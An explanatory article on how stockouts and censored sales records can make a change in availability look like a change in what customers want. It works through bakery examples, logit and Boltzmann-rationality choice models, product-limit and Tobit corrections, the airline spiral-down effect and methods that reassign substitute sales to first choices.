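# Telling a Change in What People Want from a Failure to Observe It, in Models Learned from Behavior

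## How a record of choice arises and where it can mislead

Shops, recommender systems and AI assistants all depend on estimates of what people want, which come mostly from what people choose. A supermarket forecasts demand from past sales. A video service ranks films by what its users have watched. Companies that train AI assistants ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a model to the replies. Economists use the term revealed preference for the underlying method, which infers how people rank their options from the choices they make.

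A record of choices can mislead when the choices change. If a bakery sells half as much rye bread this month as last month, its customers may want less rye, or the rye may now come late and leave the shelf empty all morning. The two cases call for opposite responses, but the sales figures can be identical, and a forecaster who has only those figures will tend to read both as a change of taste.

### From preference to record

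A customer walks into the bakery wanting rye. Before she opened the door, she already ranked rye above white and white above going home with nothing. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) treats preferences as mental states of this kind, which compare two alternatives and, in favorable circumstances, cause a choice. Many economists have instead used "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choices. The dispute matters less here because economists who hold the second view also have to know what was available. On their view, she prefers rye to white if she never takes white over rye when both are available.

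A shopper's choice set is the options she could actually have chosen at that moment. The bakery's price list is a poor guide to it. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, call the full list the feasible set and collect cases in which researchers knew little more than that. In data on English patients' choice of hospital, for instance, the researcher may not see which hospitals the referring physician offered. Conlon and Mortimer (2007), in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, point out that a shopper's choice set can also depend on what earlier shoppers bought. If someone ahead of her took the last rye loaf, her purchase of white partly reflects that person's taste.

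A customer weighs only the options in her choice set that she notices, and these make up her consideration set. A loaf on the bottom shelf may be in her choice set but not in her consideration set. Barseghyan and colleagues use "choice set" for both, but keeping them separate helps because a shop can log what was on the shelf but not what a customer noticed.

Then she chooses. If she had only one option left by this point, her choice tells an observer nothing about her preferences.

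In the last step, the till records the sale of one white loaf, but not the rye she came for. If she had bought nothing (the no-purchase option in demand models), the till would have no record of her at all. Even an accurate count of sales can hold less information than it seems to. In an example from *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026), sales of four mean that demand was four if stock remains at the end of the period, but at least four if the shelf is empty. Statisticians call data censored when they give only a limit on a quantity instead of its value.

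### Preference change, observation failure and changed prices

A preference change happens at the start of this chain. It is a change in how a person would rank the same options, given the same access to them and the same knowledge of them. Knowledge must be held fixed because new information can change how someone ranks the options without changing what she basically wants. Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left-hand one is the winner. She now prefers it, and in a loose sense her preferences have changed, but she wanted a winning ticket all along. Some writers suspect that all apparent preference change comes from new information in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences cites evidence against this view, including habit formation, behavior that shifts with hormones and age, and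 most people's memory of having once liked different things.

An observation failure is a gap that arises later in the process, between what people want and the record. It can occur because options were unavailable, nobody showed them to the person, the person overlooked them, or no one recorded the event. The person's ranking of the options can stay the same throughout.

A change in choice caused by prices or income is neither of these. If rye goes from $4 to $6 and the customer switches to white, she may still rank white, rye at $4 and rye at $6 just as she did last year. The baker has changed her options, and the till has recorded her choice correctly. Similarly, when a customer loses her job and gives up the expensive loaf, what she can afford has changed. Analysts have long confused shifts in demand with responses to price. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, recounts how the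 economist Philip Wright, in 1915, examined an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upward, as if buyers wanted more of it the more it cost. Wright saw that demand had been shifting and that the points traced out how much producers would supply at each price.

Sales totals add another complication because they combine many people's choices, while preference change is defined for one person. Conlon and Mortimer note that if the clientele changes at five o'clock and the data cover four to eight, the analyst can estimate only the mixture of the two groups. A bakery can lose its rye sales when a nearby office closes, even if nobody's preferences have changed. The example below therefore holds prices, incomes and the mix of customers fixed.

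### The logit model

To go further one needs a model of how preferences and choice sets combine into choices. The usual one is the logit model, which Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, call the most widely used model of customer choice. Every option has a positive weight. The probability that a customer picks an option is its weight divided by the total weight of everything she could do, including leaving with nothing:

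$$P(j \mid S) = \frac{w_j}{w_0 + \sum_{k \in S} w_k}$$

Here $S$ is the set of products in stock, $w_j$ is the weight of product $j$, and $w_0$ is the weight of buying nothing. When a product sells out, its probability drops to zero and its weight leaves the denominator, so the probability of every other option goes up. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so modelers usually set $w_0$ to 1. The formula is useful here because, with prices and incomes fixed, taste enters through the weights and availability through $S$.

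It also makes a strong assumption, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is on offer. People violate this assumption, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it had there also been an orange. For a shop, the more serious violations involve near-duplicates. A customer who finds no rye probably turns to another dark loaf more often than the formula predicts.

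AI researchers call the same formula Boltzmann rationality. They write each weight as an exponential, $w_j = e^{\beta r_j}$, where $r_j$ is the reward, a number for how much the person wants option $j$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit her chance of choosing the best option approaches 1, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behavior for robotics, derives the formula from an axiom about choice in mathematical psychology. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes it as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. With exactly two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*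 (2023) notes. Developers use that model to learn from people's comparisons of two answers. Because the formula is the same, a researcher who puts the wrong $S$ into it will misjudge rewards just as a baker misjudges demand.

### One set of totals, two explanations

Suppose the bakery has 100 customers a day. Rye has a weight of 2, white a weight of 1, and buying nothing a weight of 1. With both loaves on the shelf all day, the total weight is 4, so on average 50 customers buy rye, 25 buy white and 25 buy nothing.

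Now the supplier starts delivering the rye at noon, and half the customers come before noon. Those 50 people can choose only white or nothing, which have equal weights, so on average 25 buy white and 25 buy nothing. The 50 who come later choose as before, with an average of 25 buying rye, 12.5 buying white and 12.5 buying nothing. The day's expected totals are 25 for rye, 37.5 for white and 37.5 for nothing.

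Alternatively, the rye arrives at opening time as usual, but customers now like it less, and its weight has fallen from 2 to 2/3. The weights sum to 2/3 + 1 + 1 = 8/3, so rye's share is 2/3 divided by 8/3, or one quarter, while white and buying nothing have three eighths each. The expected totals are again 25 for rye, 37.5 for white and 37.5 for buying nothing.

| | Rye | White | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
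| Rye weight 2, in stock all day | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rye weight 2, missing until noon | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Rye weight 2/3, in stock all day | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

If each customer is as likely to come before noon as after, independently of the others, then under either explanation each has a one-in-four chance of leaving with rye. The daily totals therefore have the same scatter as well as the same average, and ten years of them would not help the baker tell the two explanations apart any better than one month did.

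In the late-delivery case, sales of white bread rise by half, though customers like it no more than before. Conlon and Mortimer describe how stockouts (periods in which a product is sold out) make sales understate demand for the missing product and overstate demand for its substitutes. In their data from snack vending machines at Arizona State University, the bias from ignoring stockouts was large. In the bread example, if $\beta = 1$ and buying nothing has a reward of zero, rye's reward appears to drop from about 0.69 to about −0.41. An AI system that fitted Boltzmann rationality to these sales totals, assuming rye was always available, would conclude that customers now prefer buying nothing to buying rye.

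### What "identified" means

Econometricians would say that the daily totals do not identify rye's weight. By Lewbel's definition, a quantity is identified if the model, combined with everything one could learn from unlimited data of the given kind, leaves it only one possible value. Here at least two values remain, 2 and 2/3, which Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, would call observationally equivalent.

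In fact there are infinitely many. Let rye be missing for a fraction $m$ of the day and let its weight be $w$, with white and nothing still at 1. The totals come out the same whenever

$$(1-m)\,\frac{w}{w+2} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Late delivery is the case $w = 2$, $m = 1/2$, and the pure change of taste is $w = 2/3$, $m = 0$. A mix of the two, $w = 1$ with $m = 1/4$, also fits. So does $w = 6$ with $m = 2/3$, where rye's weight has tripled but rye is unavailable for two thirds of the day. The totals therefore do not show even whether taste has moved toward rye or away from it. They do rule out any weight below 2/3, because no possible $m$ would fit it. Molinari studies partial answers of this sort, where data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range.

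A real till would give the baker less information than this, because it would not record the people who bought nothing. Sales of 25 rye and 37.5 white would then also fit an average of 87.5 customers a day, with weights of 1 for rye, 1.5 for white and 1 for buying nothing, so the baker would have to consider whether fewer people were coming in.

More totals of the same kind do not help, but a different kind of record can, such as one of which loaves were on the shelf in each hour. Wang and colleagues show that much less may be enough. They consider a retailer who counts stock only when refilling the shelves and never sees when anything sold out. In their small example, with three products and eight customers, 1,680 different sequences of purchases and walk-outs fit the same final sales. They prove that under the logit model, the opening stock and the sales totals over many periods still determine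 both the weights and the average number of customers. The baker cannot use this result because she has no record of stock to go with her totals.

She could also assume that the rye was always available. That would give her a single answer, a weight of exactly 2/3, but the precision would come from the assumption. Barseghyan and colleagues report that the most common approach to unobserved choice sets is to assume, often implicitly, that they are the same as the feasible set or a known part of it.

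### What each mistake costs

Suppose the rye has been arriving late and the baker concludes that customers want it less. She cuts her order to 25 loaves a day. Fifty customers a day would buy rye if they could, so 25 of them go without. Under the logit model, half of those buy white and the other half leave with nothing. The mistake is hard to discover. Even if the supplier goes back to delivering at opening time, the 25 loaves will sell out at about noon, and the day's totals will again be roughly 25 rye, 37.5 white and 37.5 with no purchase, as she expected.

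Now suppose customers really have lost interest in rye, but she blames the delivery. She orders 50 loaves, sells 25 and throws the rest away. She loses money every day, but because there are loaves left at closing time, sales equal demand, and within a week or two she can see that only about 25 people a day want rye. A video service that keeps recommending cartoons to a family whose children have grown up gets no such correction. It has no unsold stock to count, and the family may keep clicking on a few of the cartoons because there is little else on the screen.

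## Correcting one product's sales for stockouts

A baker who has only daily sales totals cannot tell late deliveries from a loss of interest in rye. If she also records her stock, she can estimate, for one product at a time, how much customers would have bought if it had never sold out. That estimate still includes people who bought the product only because their first choice had sold out, and removing them takes data on several products at once.

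### What a shop has to record

The correction uses three facts about each day: how many units the shop sold, how many it had to sell, and whether the product sold out. If $D$ is the day's demand and $c$ is the stock, sales are

$$s = \min(D, c).$$

On days when a product sells out, its sales are censored, meaning they give only a minimum for demand. Many shops cannot tell which days they sold out. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) note in *What is the Value of Censored Data?* that many checkout systems record sales but not sellouts, and that retailers then commonly treat sales as demand.

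The third fact would follow from the other two if stock figures were accurate, since a product has sold out when sales equal stock, but the figures are often wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found errors in 65% of them. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found errors for about the same share of products in 11 British supermarkets, where records were typically off by three or four units. Theft, spoilage, checkout mistakes and misplaced goods contribute to these errors. Even a correct total may not show that a shelf is empty, because many systems do not separate stock on the shelf from stock in the back room (Musalem, Olivares and colleagues, 2010, *Structural Estimation of the Effect of Out-of-Stocks*).

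The most harmful error for this purpose is a record that shows stock when the shelf is empty. An analyst who sees six loaves in stock and no sales will take demand to be zero, even though everyone who wanted the loaf that day went without. The ordering software uses the same figure and does not reorder, so the shelf can stay empty for a long time. Rekik and colleagues used a matched pair of city-centre stores to estimate the effect of a full stock count. Sales across the store rose by about 11% in the first two months, and the whole gain came from products whose records had overstated the stock. One pair of stores is too few to establish the size of the effect, but the recount was enough to raise sales that would have looked like weak demand.

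A slow-moving product often has days when nobody wants it, so a day without sales can't always be treated as a sellout. Someone has to check the shelf, but only for some products. Cardiff University (2026) describes a model, based on more than 1.3 million audit observations from six grocery retailers, that picks out the products most in need of a count. It flags over 80% of cases of "phantom inventory" (stock that is in the records but not on the shelf) before the retailer loses much in sales.

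### Ten days of walnut bread

Suppose the baker knows when she sold out. On five days she puts out six walnut loaves and sells 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. On another five days she puts out three and sells 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. She sold out four times, once with six loaves out and three times with three.

Her average sales are 3.0 loaves a day. This probably underestimates demand, since it treats every sellout as if the last loaf went to the last person who wanted one. Leaving out the sellout days lowers the average further, to 2.5, because those were the days when demand was high.

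The product-limit estimate, which Kaplan and Meier published in 1958, keeps the sellout days and uses them as far as they go. It climbs one loaf at a time. At each number of loaves $i$, the baker takes the days on which demand reached $i$ and she had more than $i$ loaves to sell, so that she could see whether demand went further. Call the number of such days $n_i$, and the number on which demand stopped at exactly $i$, $d_i$. The estimated chance that demand exceeds $k$ loaves is the product of the shares that went further:

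$$\hat P(D > k) = \prod_{i \le k}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Loaves | Days that could show more demand | Days on which demand stopped there | Share that went further | Chance that demand is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3/3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 |

All ten days count toward the first row. The three sellouts at three loaves still count in the second row, because demand on those days exceeded two loaves. They drop out at the third row, because she had no fourth loaf to sell.

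To get an average, she adds up the chances that demand reached one loaf, two loaves, and so on up to six: 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3.6. This average caps each day's demand at six, so a day when ten people want walnut bread counts as six.

Her sales averaged 3.6 loaves on the six-loaf days and 2.4 on the three-loaf days. If she had switched from six loaves to three at the start of a month, she would have seen sales fall by a third and might have concluded that customers were tiring of walnut bread. But at both stock levels, she sold one loaf on a fifth of the days and two loaves on another fifth. She sold out on the remaining three-loaf days, so they can't show whether demand differed from the six-loaf days. These sales therefore give her no reason to suspect a change of taste, although ten days are far too few to rule one out.

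### Demand beyond the largest stock

The product-limit estimate stops at six loaves. Demand was at least six on a fifth of days. Average demand is 3.6 if demand was exactly six on those days, and 5.6 if it was sixteen.

To go further, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution of demand. She then picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed sales most probable, using the censored likelihood:

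$$L(\theta) = \prod_{\text{stock left}} P_\theta(D = s_t)\;\prod_{\text{sold out}} P_\theta(D \ge c_t)$$

Each day with bread left over contributes to the likelihood the probability that demand equaled sales, and each sellout contributes the probability that demand was at least as large as sales. If demand is normally distributed, a density replaces the first probability, and the result is the Tobit model. In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) build this model into exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that gives recent observations the most weight, and let the stock limit change from day to day.

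The assumed shape of the demand distribution can change the estimate a great deal. If walnut-loaf demand follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, the estimated average demand over the ten days is about 3.5 loaves. A geometric distribution has a longer tail. If $p$ is the chance that demand goes one loaf further, the likelihood is $p^{30}(1-p)^6$, which is highest at $p = 5/6$ and gives an average demand of 5.0. If each day's demand is capped at six loaves, the averages are close, at 3.4 for the Poisson and 3.3 for the geometric. The models differ mainly on days when demand exceeded the largest stock, and the baker has no data in that range to choose between them.

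She can get such data by baking more on a few days. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated how much more various ordering rules would cost a shop, under the worst possible demand distribution, than if it knew the distribution. With the product-limit estimate, a few days at full stock brought the worst case close to that of a shop that had seen all its demand. For a shop that treats sales as demand, more censored days could make the worst case worse.

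### When the stock was set with demand in mind

Both corrections assume that the baker did not choose how much to bake by anticipating that day's demand. When she sells out at three loaves, the product-limit estimate in effect fills in the missing demand from days when she baked six and sold more than three. This is reasonable if she baked only three because an oven had failed, but not if she expected a quiet day.

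If she was right about the quiet days, and demand on the three sellout days was exactly three, then the plain average of 3.0 was correct and the estimate of 3.6 is too high. If instead she ran short of walnuts in a busy holiday week, and at least six people wanted a loaf on each sellout day, then the capped average was 3.9. Without the assumption, she can tell from her records only that the capped average for the ten days was between 3.0 and 3.9.

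She can make the assumption more believable by putting days she would have treated differently, such as Saturdays or promotion days, into separate groups and making an estimate for each group. This does not help if she decided how much to bake based on hunches she never wrote down.

### The spiral-down effect

If a shop bases its next order on uncorrected sales, the error can grow. Take the walnut-bread demand from the table and suppose the baker always bakes her average past sales, rounded to a whole loaf. Starting with six loaves, she sells 3.6 on average and cuts to four. With four she sells 3.0 and cuts to three. With three she sells 2.4 and cuts to two. With two she sells 1.8, which rounds back to two, so she keeps baking two loaves and sells out on four days in five. Demand hasn't changed, but she can never sell more than she bakes, so her sales figures give her no reason to bake more.

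Pedregal and Trapero simulated a shop that restocks daily, using forecasts to set each day's stock. With ordinary exponential smoothing, the stock fell systematically once stockouts began. With Tobit versions of the method, forecast errors did not depend on how much stock the shop aimed to hold. Pedregal and Trapero concede that no real manager would keep following the uncorrected forecasts as the stock kept falling.

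The classic analysis of the spiral comes from airlines, where the cause is less obvious. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, trace it to wrong assumptions about how customers behave. It works like this:

1. An airline estimates the demand for full-fare tickets, holds back seats to match, and sells the rest at a discount.
2. Some travelers would pay the full fare but buy a discount ticket when they can get one. Their purchases do not count as full-fare sales.
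3. The airline sees fewer full-fare sales than it could have made, and lowers its estimate.
4. It holds back fewer seats on the next flight. More of the flexible travelers now find discount tickets, and full-fare sales fall again.

An earlier abstract by the same three researchers, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example. A plane has 100 seats, a full-fare ticket costs 1 and a discount ticket 0.7. On average, 50 travelers will buy only discount tickets, 50 will buy either, and 50 will buy only full-fare tickets, and they arrive in that order. The best policy is to hold 95 seats for full-fare passengers. An airline that mistakenly believes there are two separate groups of 75 would hold 70, a modest error. But if it keeps updating its estimate from full-fare sales, the number of seats it holds falls to the worst possible level, even when it starts at 100. A plane full of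 discount passengers brings in 70, while five discount and 95 full-fare passengers would bring in 98.5.

Kleywegt and colleagues show that observed full-fare demand depends on how many discount seats were on offer, even if the airline corrects for sellouts by counting the people who arrive after the plane is full. Discount tickets draw customers away while full-fare tickets are still for sale. If the airline offered more discount seats, an analyst who looked only at full-fare sales would wrongly conclude that travelers had become less willing to pay.

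### Planners who order less after a sellout

In laboratory experiments, people who see only sales tend to order less than people who also see the demand that went unmet. Researchers call this censorship bias. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä looked for it at an upmarket European supermarket chain. The chain's software proposes an order for each product, and a designated employee accepts or changes it. The main data cover 20,787 ordering decisions on packaged meat and ready meals in three stores.

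Employees cut 21% of the orders the software proposed for products that had sold out in the past week, compared with 15% of its other proposed orders. Part of this gap has other causes. Adjusting for the size of the proposal, the price, the weather and other factors, a recent sellout raised the likelihood of a cut by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.7). Employees made cuts in 8.6% of all decisions, including those where the software proposed no order. They reacted more strongly to proposals that were large compared with recent orders. A sellout can lead to both reactions, because software that allows for lost sales will propose a larger order afterward.

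The predicted chance of a stockout was 0.37 when an employee cut an order after a recent sellout, and 0.15 when an employee cut an order without a recent sellout. The cut explains only part of this difference, because in the fitted model a recent sellout raises the risk of another even if the employee accepts the proposed order. This effect is more than twice as large as the extra risk from combining a cut with a recent sellout.

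Özdemir and Tenhiälä then used data from two other stores to estimate the effect of blocking employees from cutting orders within a week of a sellout. The rule would have blocked 128 of 842 cuts, and 51 of those 128 had led to a stockout. Estimated profit from avoided lost sales rose by 1.05% and inventory costs by 1.02%. The gain outweighed the added cost because the average profit on a product was about four times its inventory cost. The other 77 cuts had reduced inventory without causing a stockout. Some of the employees who made them may have known something about demand that the software did not account for, so an on-screen warning might work better than a ban.

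### Filling in the missing hours

Daily sales records don't show when a product ran out, so they don't show whether many customers or none arrived too late to buy it. Hourly records supply most of this missing information. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides such records from the Chinese online grocer Dingdong. The dataset has 50,000 series, each following one product in one store, and covers 863 perishable products and 898 stores in 18 cities from March to June 2024. Each series records hourly sales and whether the product was in stock. Fewer than 2% of products are out of stock after the 6 a.m. restocking, but 26% are by 8 p.m.

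To recover latent demand, Wang, Gu and colleagues kept the recorded sales for every hour with stock and used a model to estimate the rest from the product's sales in other hours, discounts, the weather and the calendar. Because the true demand during stockouts is unknown, they tested the models by hiding some in-stock hours, in a pattern that imitated real stockouts, and comparing the estimates with actual sales. The best model, TimesNet, is built to pick up daily and weekly cycles. Its absolute errors added up to 27.6% of actual sales, but its total was only 1.4% too high. Another model, SAITS, gave a total that was 60% too low.

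A second check, the correlation between a product's sales and the share of time it was out of stock, is less convincing. The correlation was −0.57 in the raw sales and 0.07 after TimesNet's corrections, which the paper treats as a sign of success. But high demand also empties shelves, and in the same data stockouts are more common in rain and during promotions. True demand could well be positively correlated with stockouts, in which case a value near zero would mean that some demand is still missing.

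The forecasts are a more practical test. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained several models to predict daily demand a week ahead, once on raw sales and once on recovered demand. The table gives the results for one model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, with demand recovered by TimesNet. Error is the sum of all misses as a percentage of sales, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too low overall.

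| Products | Error, raw sales | Error, recovered demand | Bias, raw sales | Bias, recovered demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.75% | 29.02% | −7.37% | +2.58% |
| High sellers | 27.95% | 23.03% | −11.46% | +0.87% |
| Low sellers | 37.04% | 37.33% | −1.72% | +7.78% |

The error falls by 2.73 percentage points overall. Another recovery method, iTransformer, gives a slightly smaller gain but almost removes the bias, leaving +0.57%. Nearly all the improvement is in products that sell well. For slow sellers, TimesNet made the forecasts slightly less accurate and clearly too high, probably because many hours of zero sales give a model little information. The scores can only come from periods without stockouts, so they do not measure forecast accuracy on days when customers wanted more than the store had.

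### Orders that overstate demand

In all these cases the record understates what people want, but it can also overstate demand when buyers expect a shortage and the supplier records their orders instead of their purchases. Suppose a mill has 100 sacks of flour and divides them in proportion to orders. Two bakeries want 80 sacks each. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 and the other 80, the first gets about 67 and the second 33. The second bakery learns from this and also orders 160 next time, so each gets 50. The mill now has orders for 320 sacks from two customers who want a total of 160. Operations researchers call this the rationing game.

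The methods above would make this error worse, since they treat an unmet order as a minimum for demand, and here it is closer to a maximum. When the shortage ends, the bakers go back to ordering 80 sacks each, or fewer if they have built up a reserve. The mill sees its orders halve and may think that customers want less of its flour, although their demand has not changed. The bakeries' flour use would be a better guide than their orders, but it too would be censored during the shortage, because they cannot use flour they never received.

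## Separating a product's own demand from that of its substitutes

Correcting one product's sales for stockouts adds back its unobserved demand, but doesn't remove the extra sales that the stockouts caused for other products. When a shop runs out of rye bread, some people who came for rye buy white instead, so sales records understate demand for rye and overstate demand for white. Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff (2009), in *Estimating primary demand for substitutable products from sales transaction data*, cite estimates that retailers worldwide recapture 45% of demand for unavailable products through substitutes, and airlines between 15% and 55%.

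### Who bought white before noon

Suppose the baker whose rye arrives at noon now records every hour which loaves are on the shelf. Of the 50 customers who come before noon, 25 want rye most, 12.5 want white and 12.5 would buy nothing in any case. Because white and buying nothing have equal weights, the 25 who want rye most split evenly between them.

| First choice | Customers before noon | Buy white | Leave with nothing |
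|---|---|---|---|
| Rye | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| White | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Nothing | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

Half of the 25 white loaves sold in the morning went to people who wanted rye.

The hourly record answers the question that the daily totals left open. If customers had lost interest in rye and it had been available all day, she would sell about 12.5 rye loaves in the afternoon, but she sells 25. Once she knows that rye was missing for half the day, only a weight of 2 fits the sales.

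It does not by itself give her the right demand for white. A common shortcut, which Vulcano and colleagues say many airline systems use, is to scale up each product's sales by the share of time it was on offer. Rye sold 25 loaves in half a day, so the baker puts its demand at 50, which is correct. White was there all day, so she leaves its figure at 37.5. Her total is now 87.5 loaves for 75 people who want bread. The extra 12.5 are the customers who switched from rye to white, whom she has counted under both.

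A few sellers can see customers' first choices directly. Casas, Martinez-Jerez and Perrone (2025), in *Demand Steering Through the Smokescreen of Stockouts*, studied cigarette vending machines in a European city. Customers learn that a brand has sold out only by pressing its button, and the machine records the press. Among brands with the same total demand, including those presses, lower-margin brands were out of stock more often. Casas and colleagues take this and other patterns as evidence that some retailers let cheap brands run out so that smokers buy more expensive ones. They estimate that stockouts lowered some manufacturers' profits by up to 21% and raised others' by up to 14%. A brand's sales can therefore grow because the retailer is slow to restock a rival brand.

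### Reassigning sales to first choices

Most shops have no such button and have to estimate first choices from sales. The baker could use only her afternoon sales, when both loaves are on the shelf. That is safe here because the delivery time has nothing to do with how many people want rye. But a shop with hundreds of products may rarely have all of them in stock, and if products run out because demand is high, dropping the hours when something is out of stock removes the busiest ones.

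Vulcano and colleagues use all the hours. Their method needs the sales of each product in each period, a yes or no for whether it was available throughout the period, and the seller's market share, meaning the share of potential customers who would buy one of its products if everything were in stock. For the bakery that share is 75%. The method then alternates between two steps, which statisticians call expectation and maximization:

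1. Using the current weights, estimate how many customers in each period had each product as their first choice.
2. Treat those estimates as if they were data, and compute new weights from them.

The first step takes two formulas. Let $W$ be the total weight of all the products and $W_S$ the total weight of those in stock, with buying nothing at 1. If a product in stock sold $z$ units, the expected number that went to people who wanted it most is

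$$z\,\frac{W_S+1}{W+1}.$$

For a missing product $j$, the method first works out how many customers must have come to produce the period's total sales $Z$, and then takes $j$'s share of them:

$$Z\,\frac{W_S+1}{W_S}\cdot\frac{w_j}{W+1}.$$

The baker can start by treating sales as first choices, 25 for rye and 37.5 for white. With a 75% market share, one person buys nothing for every three who buy, so the starting weights are 1.2 for rye and 1.8 for white. With these weights, the 25 white loaves sold before noon imply about 39 customers, of whom 30%, or 11.7, wanted rye. Of those 25 loaves, 17.5 went to people who wanted white and 7.5 to people who had settled for it. Adding the afternoon's sales, which need no reassignment, brings first choices to 36.7 for rye and 30 for white, and the baker can use these totals to calculate new weights.

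| Round | First choice rye | First choice white | Rye weight | White weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0 | 37.5 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 27.2 | 1.84 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 26.0 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 25.5 | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| Limit | 50.0 | 25.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Vulcano and colleagues stopped the calculation when another round moved no first-choice estimate by more than 0.001, which takes about 15 rounds here. They prove that the method settles at a point where small changes in the weights no longer improve the fit, though this may not be the best fit overall. In a simulated shop with five products and 15 periods, its estimates were within about 10% of the true weights.

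The method uses the same weights for the whole period, so it assumes that tastes did not change and that customers who bought white as a substitute did not come to prefer it. An analyst who suspects a change can fit separate weights to separate periods.

### Fewer visitors or less liking

The market share makes up for the till's failure to record people who bought nothing. Suppose rye is in stock all day and the number of visitors falls from 100 to 80. Sales drop from 50 rye and 25 white to 40 and 20. Sales would be the same if 100 people still came but liked both loaves less, with weights of 1 and 0.5. In both cases rye outsells white by two to one. So without a count of visitors, the baker can still tell whether customers have moved from rye to white, but not whether they want bread less.

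Knowing availability for each hour doesn't remove the problem if the number of visitors can vary by hour. Every row of this table predicts the sales she sees when rye arrives at noon: 25 white loaves in the morning, then 25 rye and 12.5 white in the afternoon.

| Rye weight | White weight | Visitors before noon | Visitors after noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 2 | 37.5 | 43.75 |

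Counting customers at the door would identify the right row. So would knowing the market share with full shelves, which is 60% in the first row, 75% in the second and 86% in the third, but sellers may find that share hard to measure. Musalem and colleagues suggest using the store's total number of transactions, or population figures. In their study of vending machines, Conlon and Mortimer assumed a base rate of 360 potential customers a day per machine, tripled it for the busiest machines, cut it to a third for the quietest, and lowered it at night and on weekends.

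The baker could also assume that equal numbers of people come before and after noon, which leaves only the middle row. Total sales are a third lower without rye, and if visitor numbers are equal, she can tell from the size of that drop how many people would rather leave than buy white. If her mornings are busier than her afternoons, as in the first row, she will pick the wrong row and overestimate how willing people are to switch.

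Some conclusions hardly depend on the choice. Rye's weight varies fourfold across the table, but the number of people whose first choice is rye ranges only from 46 to 55. Vulcano and colleagues likewise found in simulations that using the wrong market share distorted the weights more than the estimates of first-choice demand.

### When nobody knows when the product ran out

So far the baker has known which loaves each customer could buy. Many sellers count stock only when they refill, so they know that a product ran out but not when. *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution* (Anupindi, Dada and Gupta, 1998) treats the sellout times as missing data and applies expectation–maximization to them, using daily records from drinks machines with six brands. Its model avoids the logit assumption by giving each combination of available products its own rates of sale. But six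 brands can form 63 combinations, and there were too few data to estimate all the rates without further restrictions on how people substitute. The model also cannot predict sales for a combination that the machines never offered.

Conlon and Mortimer instead use a choice model to estimate when a product sold out. Suppose the baker starts the day with 25 rye loaves, sells all of them, and sells 36 white loaves, with 100 customers in all. If her current weights are 2 for rye and 1 for white, each customer buys rye with probability one half while it lasts, so the last rye loaf goes, on average, to about the fiftieth customer. White sells to one customer in four before that point and one in two after it. She therefore estimates that 12 of the white loaves sold before the rye ran out and 24 after. The actual method averages over all the moments at which the rye could have run out, re-estimates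 the weights from the divided sales, and repeats.

This works only if customers before and after the stockout have the same tastes. Otherwise, as Conlon and Mortimer point out, an analyst could not tell the effect of the stockout from that of a run of unusual customers. They also assume no pent-up demand after a stockout, unless the analyst models it separately.

Conlon and Mortimer used data from 54 snack machines that reported sales and stock roughly every four hours. About 17% of the data fell in periods when a product ran out. They fitted a nested logit model in three ways. This model groups similar snacks and estimates how strongly tastes within a group are correlated, with 0 meaning the ordinary logit pattern and 1 meaning perfect correlation.

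- Assuming that everything was always in stock gave a correlation of 0.48.
- Dropping the periods with unclear sellout times gave a value slightly below zero, which does not fit a model of people choosing what they like best.
- Dividing the sales in those periods by expectation–maximization gave 0.23.

Ignoring stockouts thus made snacks look more interchangeable than they were. Dropping the affected periods was no safer. In related versions of the model, doing so gave predicted sales of 229 snacks a week from a typical full machine, compared with 250 under the corrected method and 245 when stockouts were ignored. The corrected total is only 2% higher than the total with stockouts ignored, but the differences for individual products are larger. The correction raised predicted sales mainly for pastries and chips, which had the least space in the machines and ran out most often. It also raised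 the estimate of profit lost to stockouts by 8 to 12%.

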